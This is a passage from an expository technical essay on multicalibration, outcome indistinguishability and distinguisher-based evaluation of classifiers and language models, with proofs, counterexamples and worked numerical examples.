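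A statistic *linearizes* if its value on a mixed group always equals the average of its values on the members:

$$\rho\{D_Y\}=\mathbb E_X\big[\rho\{D_{Y|X}\}\big].$$

The auditor can safely pool outcomes across a group when a statistic linearizes, meaning that its value for the group is the average of its values for the members. Dwork and colleagues proved that a statistic linearizes exactly when it is the expected value of some function $r$ of the outcome, so that $\rho\{F\}=\mathbb E_F[r(Y)]$. Every such expected value linearizes because a group's average is the average of its members' averages. To prove the converse, let $r(y)$ be the statistic of the distribution that always produces $y$. A distribution $F$ over finitely many outcomes also describes a group in which a fraction $F(y)$ of the members is certain to have outcome $y$. Linearization then gives $\rho\{F\}=\sum_yF(y)\,r(y)$,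 which is the expected value of $r$.

The mean, the second moment $\mathbb E[Y^2]$ and the probability of staying more than a week all linearize. The variance doesn't, because it is 0 whenever the outcome is certain, so $r$ would be 0 everywhere and every distribution would have variance 0. The median doesn't either. When the outcome is certain, the median is that outcome, so $r(y)$ would be $y$ and the median would always equal the mean. The full list of 32 probabilities does linearize, and for that statistic Oblivious OI is the same as Generative OI, because every test is oblivious and only one model is consistent.

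### The equivalence with Oblivious OI

For linearizing statistics, multicalibration and Oblivious OI are two forms of the same requirement. To get from OI to multicalibration, take any $c$ in $\mathcal C$ and build a distinguisher $A_c$ that accepts with probability

$$\Pr\big[A_c(x,y;\nu)=1\big]=\frac{1+\langle c(x,\nu),r(y)\rangle}{2}.$$

The scaling of $c$ and $r$ keeps this between 0 and 1. Averaging over outcomes from $F$ replaces $r(y)$ by $\rho\{F\}$, so the test is oblivious. Subtracting the modelled acceptance rate from the real one cancels the 1/2 and leaves half the multicalibration violation for $c$. If the two rates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every test, the predictor is therefore multicalibrated with $\alpha\le2\varepsilon$. Each $A_c$ calls $c$ once, so running a test takes about as much computation as evaluating its function.

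The other direction starts from an arbitrary oblivious test. Fix the individual and the prediction, and write $h(\rho\{F\})$ for the acceptance probability on $F$. If we mix two distributions $F$ and $G$ in equal parts, the test's acceptance rate on the mixture is the average of its rates on $F$ and $G$. Since $\rho$ linearizes, its value on the mixture is also the average. So $h$ maps averages to averages, and the same goes for unequal mixtures, which means that $h$ must be linear up to a constant:

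$$h(\rho\{F\})=\ell\,\big\langle c_A(x,\nu),\rho\{F\}\big\rangle+\tau .$$

Here $c_A$ has the scaling that multicalibration requires, and $\ell$ absorbs whatever size is left over. The tests that Farina and Perdomo use, which are weighted sums of fixed functions of the outcome, have this form too. Subtracting the modelled acceptance rate from the real one gives

$$\varepsilon_A=\ell\;\mathbb E_X\big[\big\langle c_A(X,\tilde\rho(X)),\;\rho^*(X)-\tilde\rho(X)\big\rangle\big].$$

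This argument doesn't construct $c_A$ from the test, but one can recover $c_A$ by running the test on outcomes from a few known distributions and solving a system of linear equations, provided the distributions' statistics differ enough from one another.

The published theorem states that multicalibration at level $\alpha$ gives OI with $\varepsilon\le\alpha$. The proof bounds the advantage by $\alpha/\ell$, where $\ell$ can be taken to be at least 1. But the equality above gives $\ell\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/\ell$, and the stated bound is false in general.

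The following counterexample shows that the claim $\varepsilon\le\alpha$ can fail whatever the choice of $\mathcal C$. Let outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and let the statistic be the first two moments, scaled to $s_1=2\,\mathbb E[Y]-1$ and $s_2=2\,\mathbb E[Y^2]-1$. Consider the test that accepts $y$ with probability $4(y-y^2)$. Its acceptance rate is $2s_1-2s_2$, so $\ell=4$. Suppose that everyone's outcome is always 1/2, and that the predictor gives everyone the moments of a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. Then the test always accepts real outcomes and never accepts modelled ones, so its advantage is 1. The true statistics are $(0,-1/2)$ and the predicted ones are $(0,0)$, so the multicalibration violation is at most 1/2 for any permitted $c$, and only 1/4 for this test's $c_A$.

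The equivalence still holds with $\varepsilon\le\ell\alpha$, where $\ell$ is the test's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its acceptance probability can change with the statistic. For a fixed statistic, this factor is constant but can be large. For example, with four moments instead of two, the test that accepts with probability $(8y^2-8y+1)^2$ has $\ell=144$.

### Variance and other central moments

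The variance is the second *central* moment. The $k$-th central moment of a distribution is the expected value of $(Y-\mu)^k$, where $\mu$ is the distribution's own mean. When we pool several people's outcomes, the variance of the pool is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. In the group of zeros and ones, the entire 1/4 comes from the means. If everyone in the pool has the same mean, that term disappears and the variance linearizes. Jung and colleagues observed that the same is true of all higher central moments, and built *mean-conditioned moment multicalibration* on this fact. The learner predicts a mean and a central moment for each person. Among the members of any group in the collection who receive roughly the same pair of predictions, the mean and the moment of the pooled outcomes must both be close to the predicted values.

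Given a mean predictor $\bar\mu$, the learner can treat $(y-\bar\mu(x))^k$ as an ordinary label and multicalibrate its mean. But this changes which people share a pair of predictions, so the predicted means may no longer be right on the new sets. Jung and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between correcting the mean and moment predictions, and they proved that it stops after a small number of rounds.

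Dwork and colleagues train a learner to predict the mean and the second moment, both of which linearize, rather than any central moment. They then compute the variance as the second moment minus the squared mean. Among people who share both predictions, this variance is calibrated too.

Predicted means and variances can be used to construct intervals for the outcome. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of outcomes lie within $\sqrt{\sigma^2/\delta}$ of the mean, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. If a set of patients all have a predicted mean stay of 5 days and a predicted variance of 4, then (ignoring calibration error) at least 75% of them stay between 1 and 9 days. The same bound holds within every sufficiently large group in the collection.

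A learner that predicts the spread of outcomes but not the mean gets no useful guarantee. Suppose it predicts that every central moment from the second upwards is 0 for everyone. Dwork and colleagues show that this absurd prediction can satisfy even Existential OI, which requires a suitable model to exist but doesn't require the learner to find it. One such model draws a single outcome for each person from Nature's distribution in advance, then always returns that outcome for that person. Each person's modelled distribution is a single point, so all its central moments are 0. Across the population, the memorized outcomes look just like real ones because they are a sample from Nature's distribution.

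The proposition is stated for any family of distinguishers, but the proof needs extra conditions. The population must contain many distinct individuals, none of whom makes up much of it, so that chance differences average out. The tests must also be fixed before the outcomes are drawn, and there can't be too many of them. With $N$ equally likely individuals, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a suitable memorizing model exists whenever $N>\ln(2|\mathcal A|)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. For a million tests and $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 73,000 individuals are enough. But the construction can fail if the family contains a test for every subset of the population. For example, when each real outcome is a fair coin flip, any memorized list of outcomes gives some subset test an advantage of at least 1/4.

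If tests can see the predicted mean, a learner can pass with a predicted variance of 0 only if its predicted means nearly match the actual outcomes. When the predicted mean is $\tilde\mu(x)$ and the predicted variance is 0, a consistent model must always return $\tilde\mu(x)$. For outcomes between 0 and 1, a test can accept with probability $(y-\tilde\mu(x))^2$. It never accepts modelled outcomes, and it accepts real ones at a rate equal to the mean squared error of the predicted means, so it distinguishes the two unless that error is small.

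Even after conditioning on the mean, the predicted variances can be wrong for individuals. In the group of zeros and ones, a predictor can give everybody a mean of 1/2 and a second moment of 1/2. These predictions are perfectly calibrated on the whole group and imply a variance of 1/4, which is right for the group, but each member's variance is 0. The predictor fails only if the collection contains a function that picks out the zeros or the ones better than chance. The intervals have the same limitation. Jung and colleagues describe a drug that brings the blood pressure of 95% of patients into the range of 70 to 80, while blood pressure tends to rise in patients with a particular background.

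### Statistics that do not linearize

Later work has widened the class of usable statistics. In *The Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) use the pooled definition of calibration, which requires that among people who receive prediction $\gamma$, the statistic of the pooled outcomes is $\gamma$. They call a statistic sensible for calibration if the true values always pass this check. A statistic can be sensible without linearizing, as long as it has *convex level sets*, meaning that when several people share the same value, their pooled outcomes have that value too. The median and other quantiles have this property, but the variance doesn't.

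The proof that convex level sets are necessary uses a population of two people. Suppose two distributions share the value $\gamma$ but some mixture of them doesn't. Each person gets one of the distributions, and their shares of the population match the mixture. The true predictor gives both people $\gamma$, but the statistic of their combined outcomes isn't $\gamma$, so the predictor isn't calibrated. Under mild technical conditions, a continuous single-number statistic has convex level sets exactly when it is *elicitable*, meaning that it minimizes the expected value of some loss function, as the mean does for squared error. So a learner can multicalibrate such a statistic if and only if ordinary regression can estimate it directly. Noarov and Roth's algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a predicted value where the predictions are miscalibrated and shifts them. Each shift lowers the expected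 loss, so the process ends.

But the guarantee is weaker than it is for linearizing statistics. Suppose a third of patients always stay one day, a third two days and a third nine days. Predicting a median of two days for everyone is calibrated in the pooled sense, but the average of the patients' own medians is four days.

Oblivious OI doesn't extend to medians. A distribution with 60% of its probability on outcome $a$ and 40% on outcome $b$ has the same median as one that always produces $a$. A test that is oblivious to everything except the median must accept both equally often, so it must treat $a$ and $b$ alike. Since this holds for any $a$ and $b$, the test can't depend on the outcome. The test "accept if the outcome is at most the predicted median" is useful but narrowly fails the definition. For continuous outcomes, it accepts half the time under every consistent model, but its acceptance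 rate on other distributions depends on more than their median. A looser definition that only required all consistent models to give the same acceptance rate would allow such tests and cover quantiles.

When stays are counted in whole days, the median may not be unique. If half of patients stay at most three days and the other half at least five, any number from three to five is a median. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) treats such statistics as sets of values. It also notes that statisticians independently developed a largely overlapping theory, called T-calibration, at the same time as Noarov and Roth. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) extends the theory from groups to real-valued functions, and to a stricter condition under which the function may change with the predicted value.

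When a statistic cannot be multicalibrated on its own, the remedy is again to predict another statistic alongside it. Noarov and Roth generalize the mean-and-variance pair to any statistic that becomes elicitable once another one is fixed. Their main new example is conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst tail, which a learner can multicalibrate only together with the quantile where the tail begins. Lu and colleagues allow longer chains of statistics. One of their examples uses the mean length of hospital stay, the variance around that mean, and the skewness, which separates patients whose stays vary evenly from those who usually leave on time but occasionally stay very long.

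Lu and colleagues also showed that with $k\ge2$ statistics in the chain and a moderate number of groups, the learner needs about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ observed outcomes, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. The exponent depends on $k$ because they add up the absolute errors over all combinations of predicted values, and there are about $(1/\varepsilon)^k$ of these. This amounts to running a separate test for every pattern of over- and underestimates, and the logarithm of the number of patterns is about $(1/\varepsilon)^k$. Multiplying that logarithm by the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ gives the bound. For mean, variance and skewness at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is on the order of $10^5$ patients, compared with $10^{32}$ in the earlier bound for full multicalibration of all 32 probabilities.

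## What the framework says about evaluating generative models

The definition of Generative OI in *Beyond Bernoulli* works for any kind of individual and outcome, though the paper doesn't evaluate an image generator or a language model. For example, the individual can be a prompt and the outcome a language model's answer, or they can be a caption and an image. The paper's learning algorithm is infeasible for outcomes as large as whole texts. Checking a finished model takes much less computation, because it requires only samples as long as the tests don't need the full predicted distribution.

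### Measuring the largest gap

An evaluator first fixes a list of tests, then collects real cases that the model has not seen and has the model generate one outcome for each. For each test, the evaluator measures the gap between how often it accepts the real outcomes and how often it accepts the generated ones. The largest gap estimates the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the model passes the whole list. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 8,500 cases are enough to estimate the gaps for 1,000 tests to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 14,000 are enough for a million tests. The same cases can be used for all the tests because the model no longer changes, as it did during learning.

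Accuracy, the usual score for classifiers, can miss errors that this procedure finds. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, repeat an example from earlier work in which every outcome is a fair coin flip. Guesses based on the correct forecast, 50/50 for everybody, are right half the time, and so are guesses based on a forecast that everybody's outcome is certain to be "yes". The test "accept if the outcome is yes" distinguishes the two forecasts. It accepts half of the real outcomes, half of those sampled from the first forecast and all of those sampled from the second, so the gap in acceptance rates between real and sampled outcomes is 0 for the first forecast and 0.5 for the second.

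Another common score is the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the real data. Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023), in *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, point out that this is hard to interpret when the data consist of a single huge object, such as a social network, because even the model with the highest likelihood may have only a tiny chance of producing that network. They propose asking instead whether tests can distinguish the model's networks from the real one. For example, a test can pick a random link and accept if it connects one given set of people to another.

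A small gap means that the generated outcomes resemble the real ones, not that they are good. If 8% of human answers contain an arithmetic mistake but only 1% of a language model's answers do, a test that accepts answers with a mistake has an advantage of 0.07. At a tolerance of 0.05, the model therefore fails because it makes fewer mistakes than people do. An evaluator who wants correct answers should compare the model with a source of correct answers, or count the mistakes.

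### Training a distinguisher

Writing a good list of tests by hand is difficult, but a computer can learn a test from examples of real and generated outcomes. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, use this idea in training. One network, the generator, produces images. Another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. This process doesn't give a clear score for the finished generator, because the discriminator may fail either because the generator is good or because the discriminator is weak.

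Chen and Lei train a distinguisher only to evaluate a finished classifier. They treat the classifier as a black box that gives a probability for each possible label.

1. For every case in a held-out dataset, draw a new label at random from the classifier's probabilities. Each case now has a real label and a generated one.
2. On part of the data, train a distinguisher that takes a case and a label and outputs a score, which should be higher for generated labels.
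3. On the remaining data, compare every real example with every generated one, and compute the fraction of pairs in which the generated example has the higher score.

This fraction estimates the distinguisher's *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random generated example scores higher than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

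No classifier is perfect, so Chen and Lei test whether it is close enough to Nature. Let $\kappa$ be the AUC of the best possible distinguisher minus 0.5. The hypothesis is that $\kappa$ is below a chosen tolerance $\delta$. No trained distinguisher can have a higher true AUC than the best one, so an AUC clearly above $0.5+\delta$ is evidence against the hypothesis. At the 5% level, the test rejects it when

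$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\big(\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}-0.5-\delta\big)}{\hat\sigma}>1.645 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of cases used for scoring and $\hat\sigma$ measures the sampling noise. The smallest $\delta$ that the test does not reject is a 95% lower confidence bound on $\kappa$, and the evaluator can report that number instead of choosing $\delta$ beforehand. With enough data, a poor distinguisher doesn't cause extra false rejections, but it can let a bad classifier pass.

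Setting aside part of the data for training leaves less for scoring. Chen and Lei therefore also use *cross-fitting*, which divides the data into, say, five parts and scores each part with a distinguisher trained on the other four. Their proof for this version requires a stable training method, meaning replacing one training example barely changes the distinguisher.

The procedure was tested on simulated yes-or-no labels with 200 features and 1,000 to 3,000 cases. When the classifier had exactly the right probabilities, the cross-fitted test wrongly rejected it in 3.6% to 5.2% of 500 runs, close to the intended 5%. When the sign of every coefficient in the classifier was reversed, cross-fitting detected the error at stricter settings than a single split did, and both did better than an earlier test called GRASP. In another simulation, where only five of the 200 features mattered, a distinguisher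 designed to pick out a few important features detected errors much better than ordinary logistic regression or XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The result of an evaluation therefore depends on how well the distinguisher suits the data.

Chen and Lei also compared three classifiers on two standard collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten labels. They trained the classifiers on 10,000 images and used the other 60,000 for the evaluation, with XGBoost as the distinguisher.

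| Images | Classifier | Accuracy | Lower bound on $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Digits | Random forest | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Digits | XGBoost | 0.95 | 0.014 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Clothing | Random forest | 0.86 | 0.070 |
| Clothing | XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.021 |

On the digits, the random forest and XGBoost are equally accurate, but the random forest's sampled labels are much easier to tell from real ones. This is probably because a random forest averages many decision trees, which can spread probability over several digits even when an image has only one plausible reading. Its most probable label is then usually right, but a label sampled from its probabilities is wrong more often. The comparison is limited because the distinguisher was also an XGBoost model and may miss the same patterns as the XGBoost classifier. The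 bounds of 0.014 and 0.021 don't prove that this classifier is close to Nature.

### What an AUC of 0.6 shows

The AUC is related to the *total variation distance* $d$, which is the largest advantage that any yes-or-no test can have, with no limit on computation. Cai, Lei and Roeder (2021), in *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Independence Test for High Dimension Data*, proved that

$$\frac d2\;\le\;\kappa\;\le\;d .$$

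The lower bound holds because a yes-or-no test with advantage $d$ has an AUC of $0.5+d/2$ if we break ties at random. The upper bound holds because a distinguisher given two real examples would rank the first higher half the time, and replacing the second with a generated one changes that probability by at most $d$.

(Both papers print these bounds as a quarter and a half of the distance, because the proof measures distance on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference matters in Chen and Lei's simulation with reversed coefficients, where they give a distance of 0.69 and a $\kappa$ of about 0.45. These numbers fit the formula above but not the printed one, so the 0.69 must be on the usual scale from 0 to 1.)

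Suppose a trained distinguisher has a true AUC of 0.6. Then $\kappa$ and $d$ are both at least 0.1. If the distinguisher outputs only yes or no, its advantage is 0.2, so $d$ is at least 0.2. Neither result puts an upper limit on $d$, because a better distinguisher may exist. In the earlier example of patients whose survival is settled in advance, predicting 1/2 for everyone leaves every efficient distinguisher with an AUC of about 0.5, even though $d$ is 1/2.

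### Language models and next-token loss

Chen and Lei's theory is for classifiers with a fixed set of labels. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a guarantee for text. Its *next-$k$-token distinguisher* reads the beginning of a document and the $k$ tokens that follow, and accepts or rejects. In OI terms, the beginning is the individual and the next $k$ tokens are the outcome. The distinguisher's advantage is the gap between its acceptance rates on real continuations and on the model's continuations of the same beginnings, averaged over all positions in the documents. For example, a model that generates each word from only the previous two will often produce ungrammatical sentences, which a distinguisher can detect by checking four or more words at a time.

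Language models usually learn by minimizing the *next-token loss*, which is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Cao and Vempala showed that if some distinguisher has advantage $\alpha$, then a somewhat larger model can lower this loss by at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k} .$$

The proof resembles the reweighting argument in the 2022 paper, but it comes from other work on next-token prediction and does not apply the 2022 theorem. It cuts the document into blocks of $k$ tokens, lowers the probability of blocks that the distinguisher accepts too often in the model's text, and rescales. Overlapping blocks can't be reweighted at the same time, so the proof uses the best of the $k$ possible starting points for the cuts, which is where the factor $k$ comes from.

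An evaluator can also use this result in reverse. Suppose a model has the lowest possible loss for its size, and the best model of the next size up lowers that loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$. Then no distinguisher within the size limit has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the smaller model, since such a distinguisher could be used to lower the loss by at least that much. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the threshold is 0.00025 per token. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the loss starts at no more than $\ln V$ and never falls below zero, so at most $4k\ln V/\varepsilon^2$ increases in size can bring a reduction that large. If we choose the starting size at random from a range of ten times that many consecutive sizes, the first comparison shows a reduction below the threshold with probability at least 0.9.

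The resulting theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and update an internal memory. Against distinguishers of size $\ell$, it guarantees a model of size about $k^2(\ell+k)/\varepsilon^4$, regardless of document length. Unlike adversarial training and the 2022 algorithm, this approach doesn't require finding a distinguisher.

But the bound on the model's running time grows exponentially with $k$, because the construction sums over all possible blocks of $k$ tokens. Cao and Vempala argue that this seems inevitable for some kinds of text. For example, each document might give a large random number followed by its prime factors. A distinguisher can quickly check that the factors are prime and multiply to that number, but a model given only the number has to find the factors, which most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do.

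The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each size, which ordinary training methods don't guarantee. It does not establish how much training data this would take. Since every beginning comes from a real document, the definition does not directly cover a model that continues its own text for many pages.

### What a pass leaves open

A failed test reveals a specific fault, but passing shows only that the chosen tests found no gap above $\varepsilon$. Even at $\varepsilon=0.01$, a language model can pass while answering one prompt in a hundred with nonsense that no person would write. Errors may also be concentrated in a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, acceptance rates within it can differ by 0.5 without the overall gap exceeding 0.01. Evaluators can collect extra cases from small groups and measure the gaps there separately. They can also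 lower $\varepsilon$, but halving it takes about four times as many cases.

In the basic definition, a test sees only one case at a time. Dwork and colleagues note that for a rich enough family, the guarantee extends to tests that see several cases together, but the permitted advantage grows in proportion to their number. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guarantee is empty for a test that sees 100 cases. This matters for variety, because an image generator that always returns the same picture for a given caption may pass if captions rarely repeat, much as the memorizing model did. *Representative Language Generation* (Peale, Raman and Reingold, 2025) addresses a related lack of variety by requiring each group of interest to appear in the output about as often as in the training data.

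Tests with limited computation also can't enforce certain exact properties. Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits, and exactly $m$ strings get a 1. Verifying the count would mean reading all $2^n$ values, so a generated function with a slightly wrong count can pass every efficient test. Hu and colleagues therefore build the exact count into the model, so their learner produces only functions that have exactly $m$ ones and still pass the chosen tests.

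Farina and Perdomo give an example in which a forecast passes although it leaves out most of what can happen. Every day, their algorithm forecasts the joint distribution of rainfall in the 50 US states. The tests check the mean for each state and the covariance for each pair of states, in combination with features such as atmospheric measurements. If storms that hit Massachusetts usually hit Rhode Island too, the forecasts must reflect that. The forecasts pass even though each one puts all its probability on just 51 rainfall patterns. The real pattern will almost never match any of the 51 exactly. A test that checked whether a pattern was on the forecast's list would therefore have an advantage close to 1, but the family contains no such test.

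Even for the means, the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. If the features and the test's weights are vectors of length at most 1, then after ten years of daily forecasts the bound on the average gap for a state's mean is about 0.11. Farina and Perdomo scale rainfall so that the 50 values form a vector of length at most 1, which limits a typical state's value to about 0.14. The bound is therefore nearly as large as the scaled rainfall, although the actual gap may be much smaller.

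The forecasts have only 51 patterns but may be good enough for some purposes, such as estimating the mean and variance of total national rainfall, which depend only on the states' means and covariances. They may be badly wrong about the chance of a drought in all 50 states at once, which depends on more than the means and covariances.

### Passing tests without knowledge

The rainfall algorithm works by correcting its past errors, so it requires no knowledge of weather. Farina and Perdomo trace this approach to research on testing forecasters, including work by Foster and Vohra (1998) and by Sandroni and others (2003). Troublingly, that research showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process being forecast can pass a broad class of tests.

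For example, suppose the only test is whether the number of rainy days matches the number forecast. The forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain whenever there have been more rainy days than forecast so far, and a 0% chance otherwise. The two totals then never differ by more than one day, whatever the weather.

This trick depends on feedback after every forecast. A model finished before the evaluation begins gets no feedback from the held-out cases, so it can't pass by correcting its errors along the way.

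Even with feedback, predictions that pass a rich enough family of tests support good decisions, however the forecaster arrived at them. Suppose a hospital must choose an action for each patient, and a loss function between 0 and 1 gives the cost of each action for each possible length of stay. For a patient $x$, the hospital chooses the action $a(x)$ with the lowest expected loss under the model. Let $c$ be any other rule for choosing actions, such as a short decision tree. Suppose the family has a test that accepts with probability equal to the loss of $a(x)$, and another that does the same for $c(x)$. Then OI gives

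$$\text{real loss of }a\;\le\;\text{modelled loss of }a+\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{modelled loss of }c+\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{real loss of }c+2\varepsilon .$$

The middle step holds because $a(x)$ is the best action for each patient under the model. The tests must have access to the predictions, since $a(x)$ depends on them.

The hospital therefore does almost as well as it would with any rule $c$ that the tests cover. The same model works for other loss functions, without retraining, if the family includes the corresponding tests. This property is called *omniprediction*. Dwork and colleagues credit Gopalan and others with proving that every multicalibrated predictor has it. Farina and Perdomo hope that their method will lead to faster omniprediction algorithms for more complex outcomes.

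The guarantee covers only the losses and rules in the family. The rainfall forecasts can support decisions whose losses depend on means and covariances, but a dam operator concerned about extreme floods needs tests for extreme rainfall. Similarly, a rule that uses a genetic marker that none of the tests use may lead to much better outcomes for patients than $a(x)$ does.
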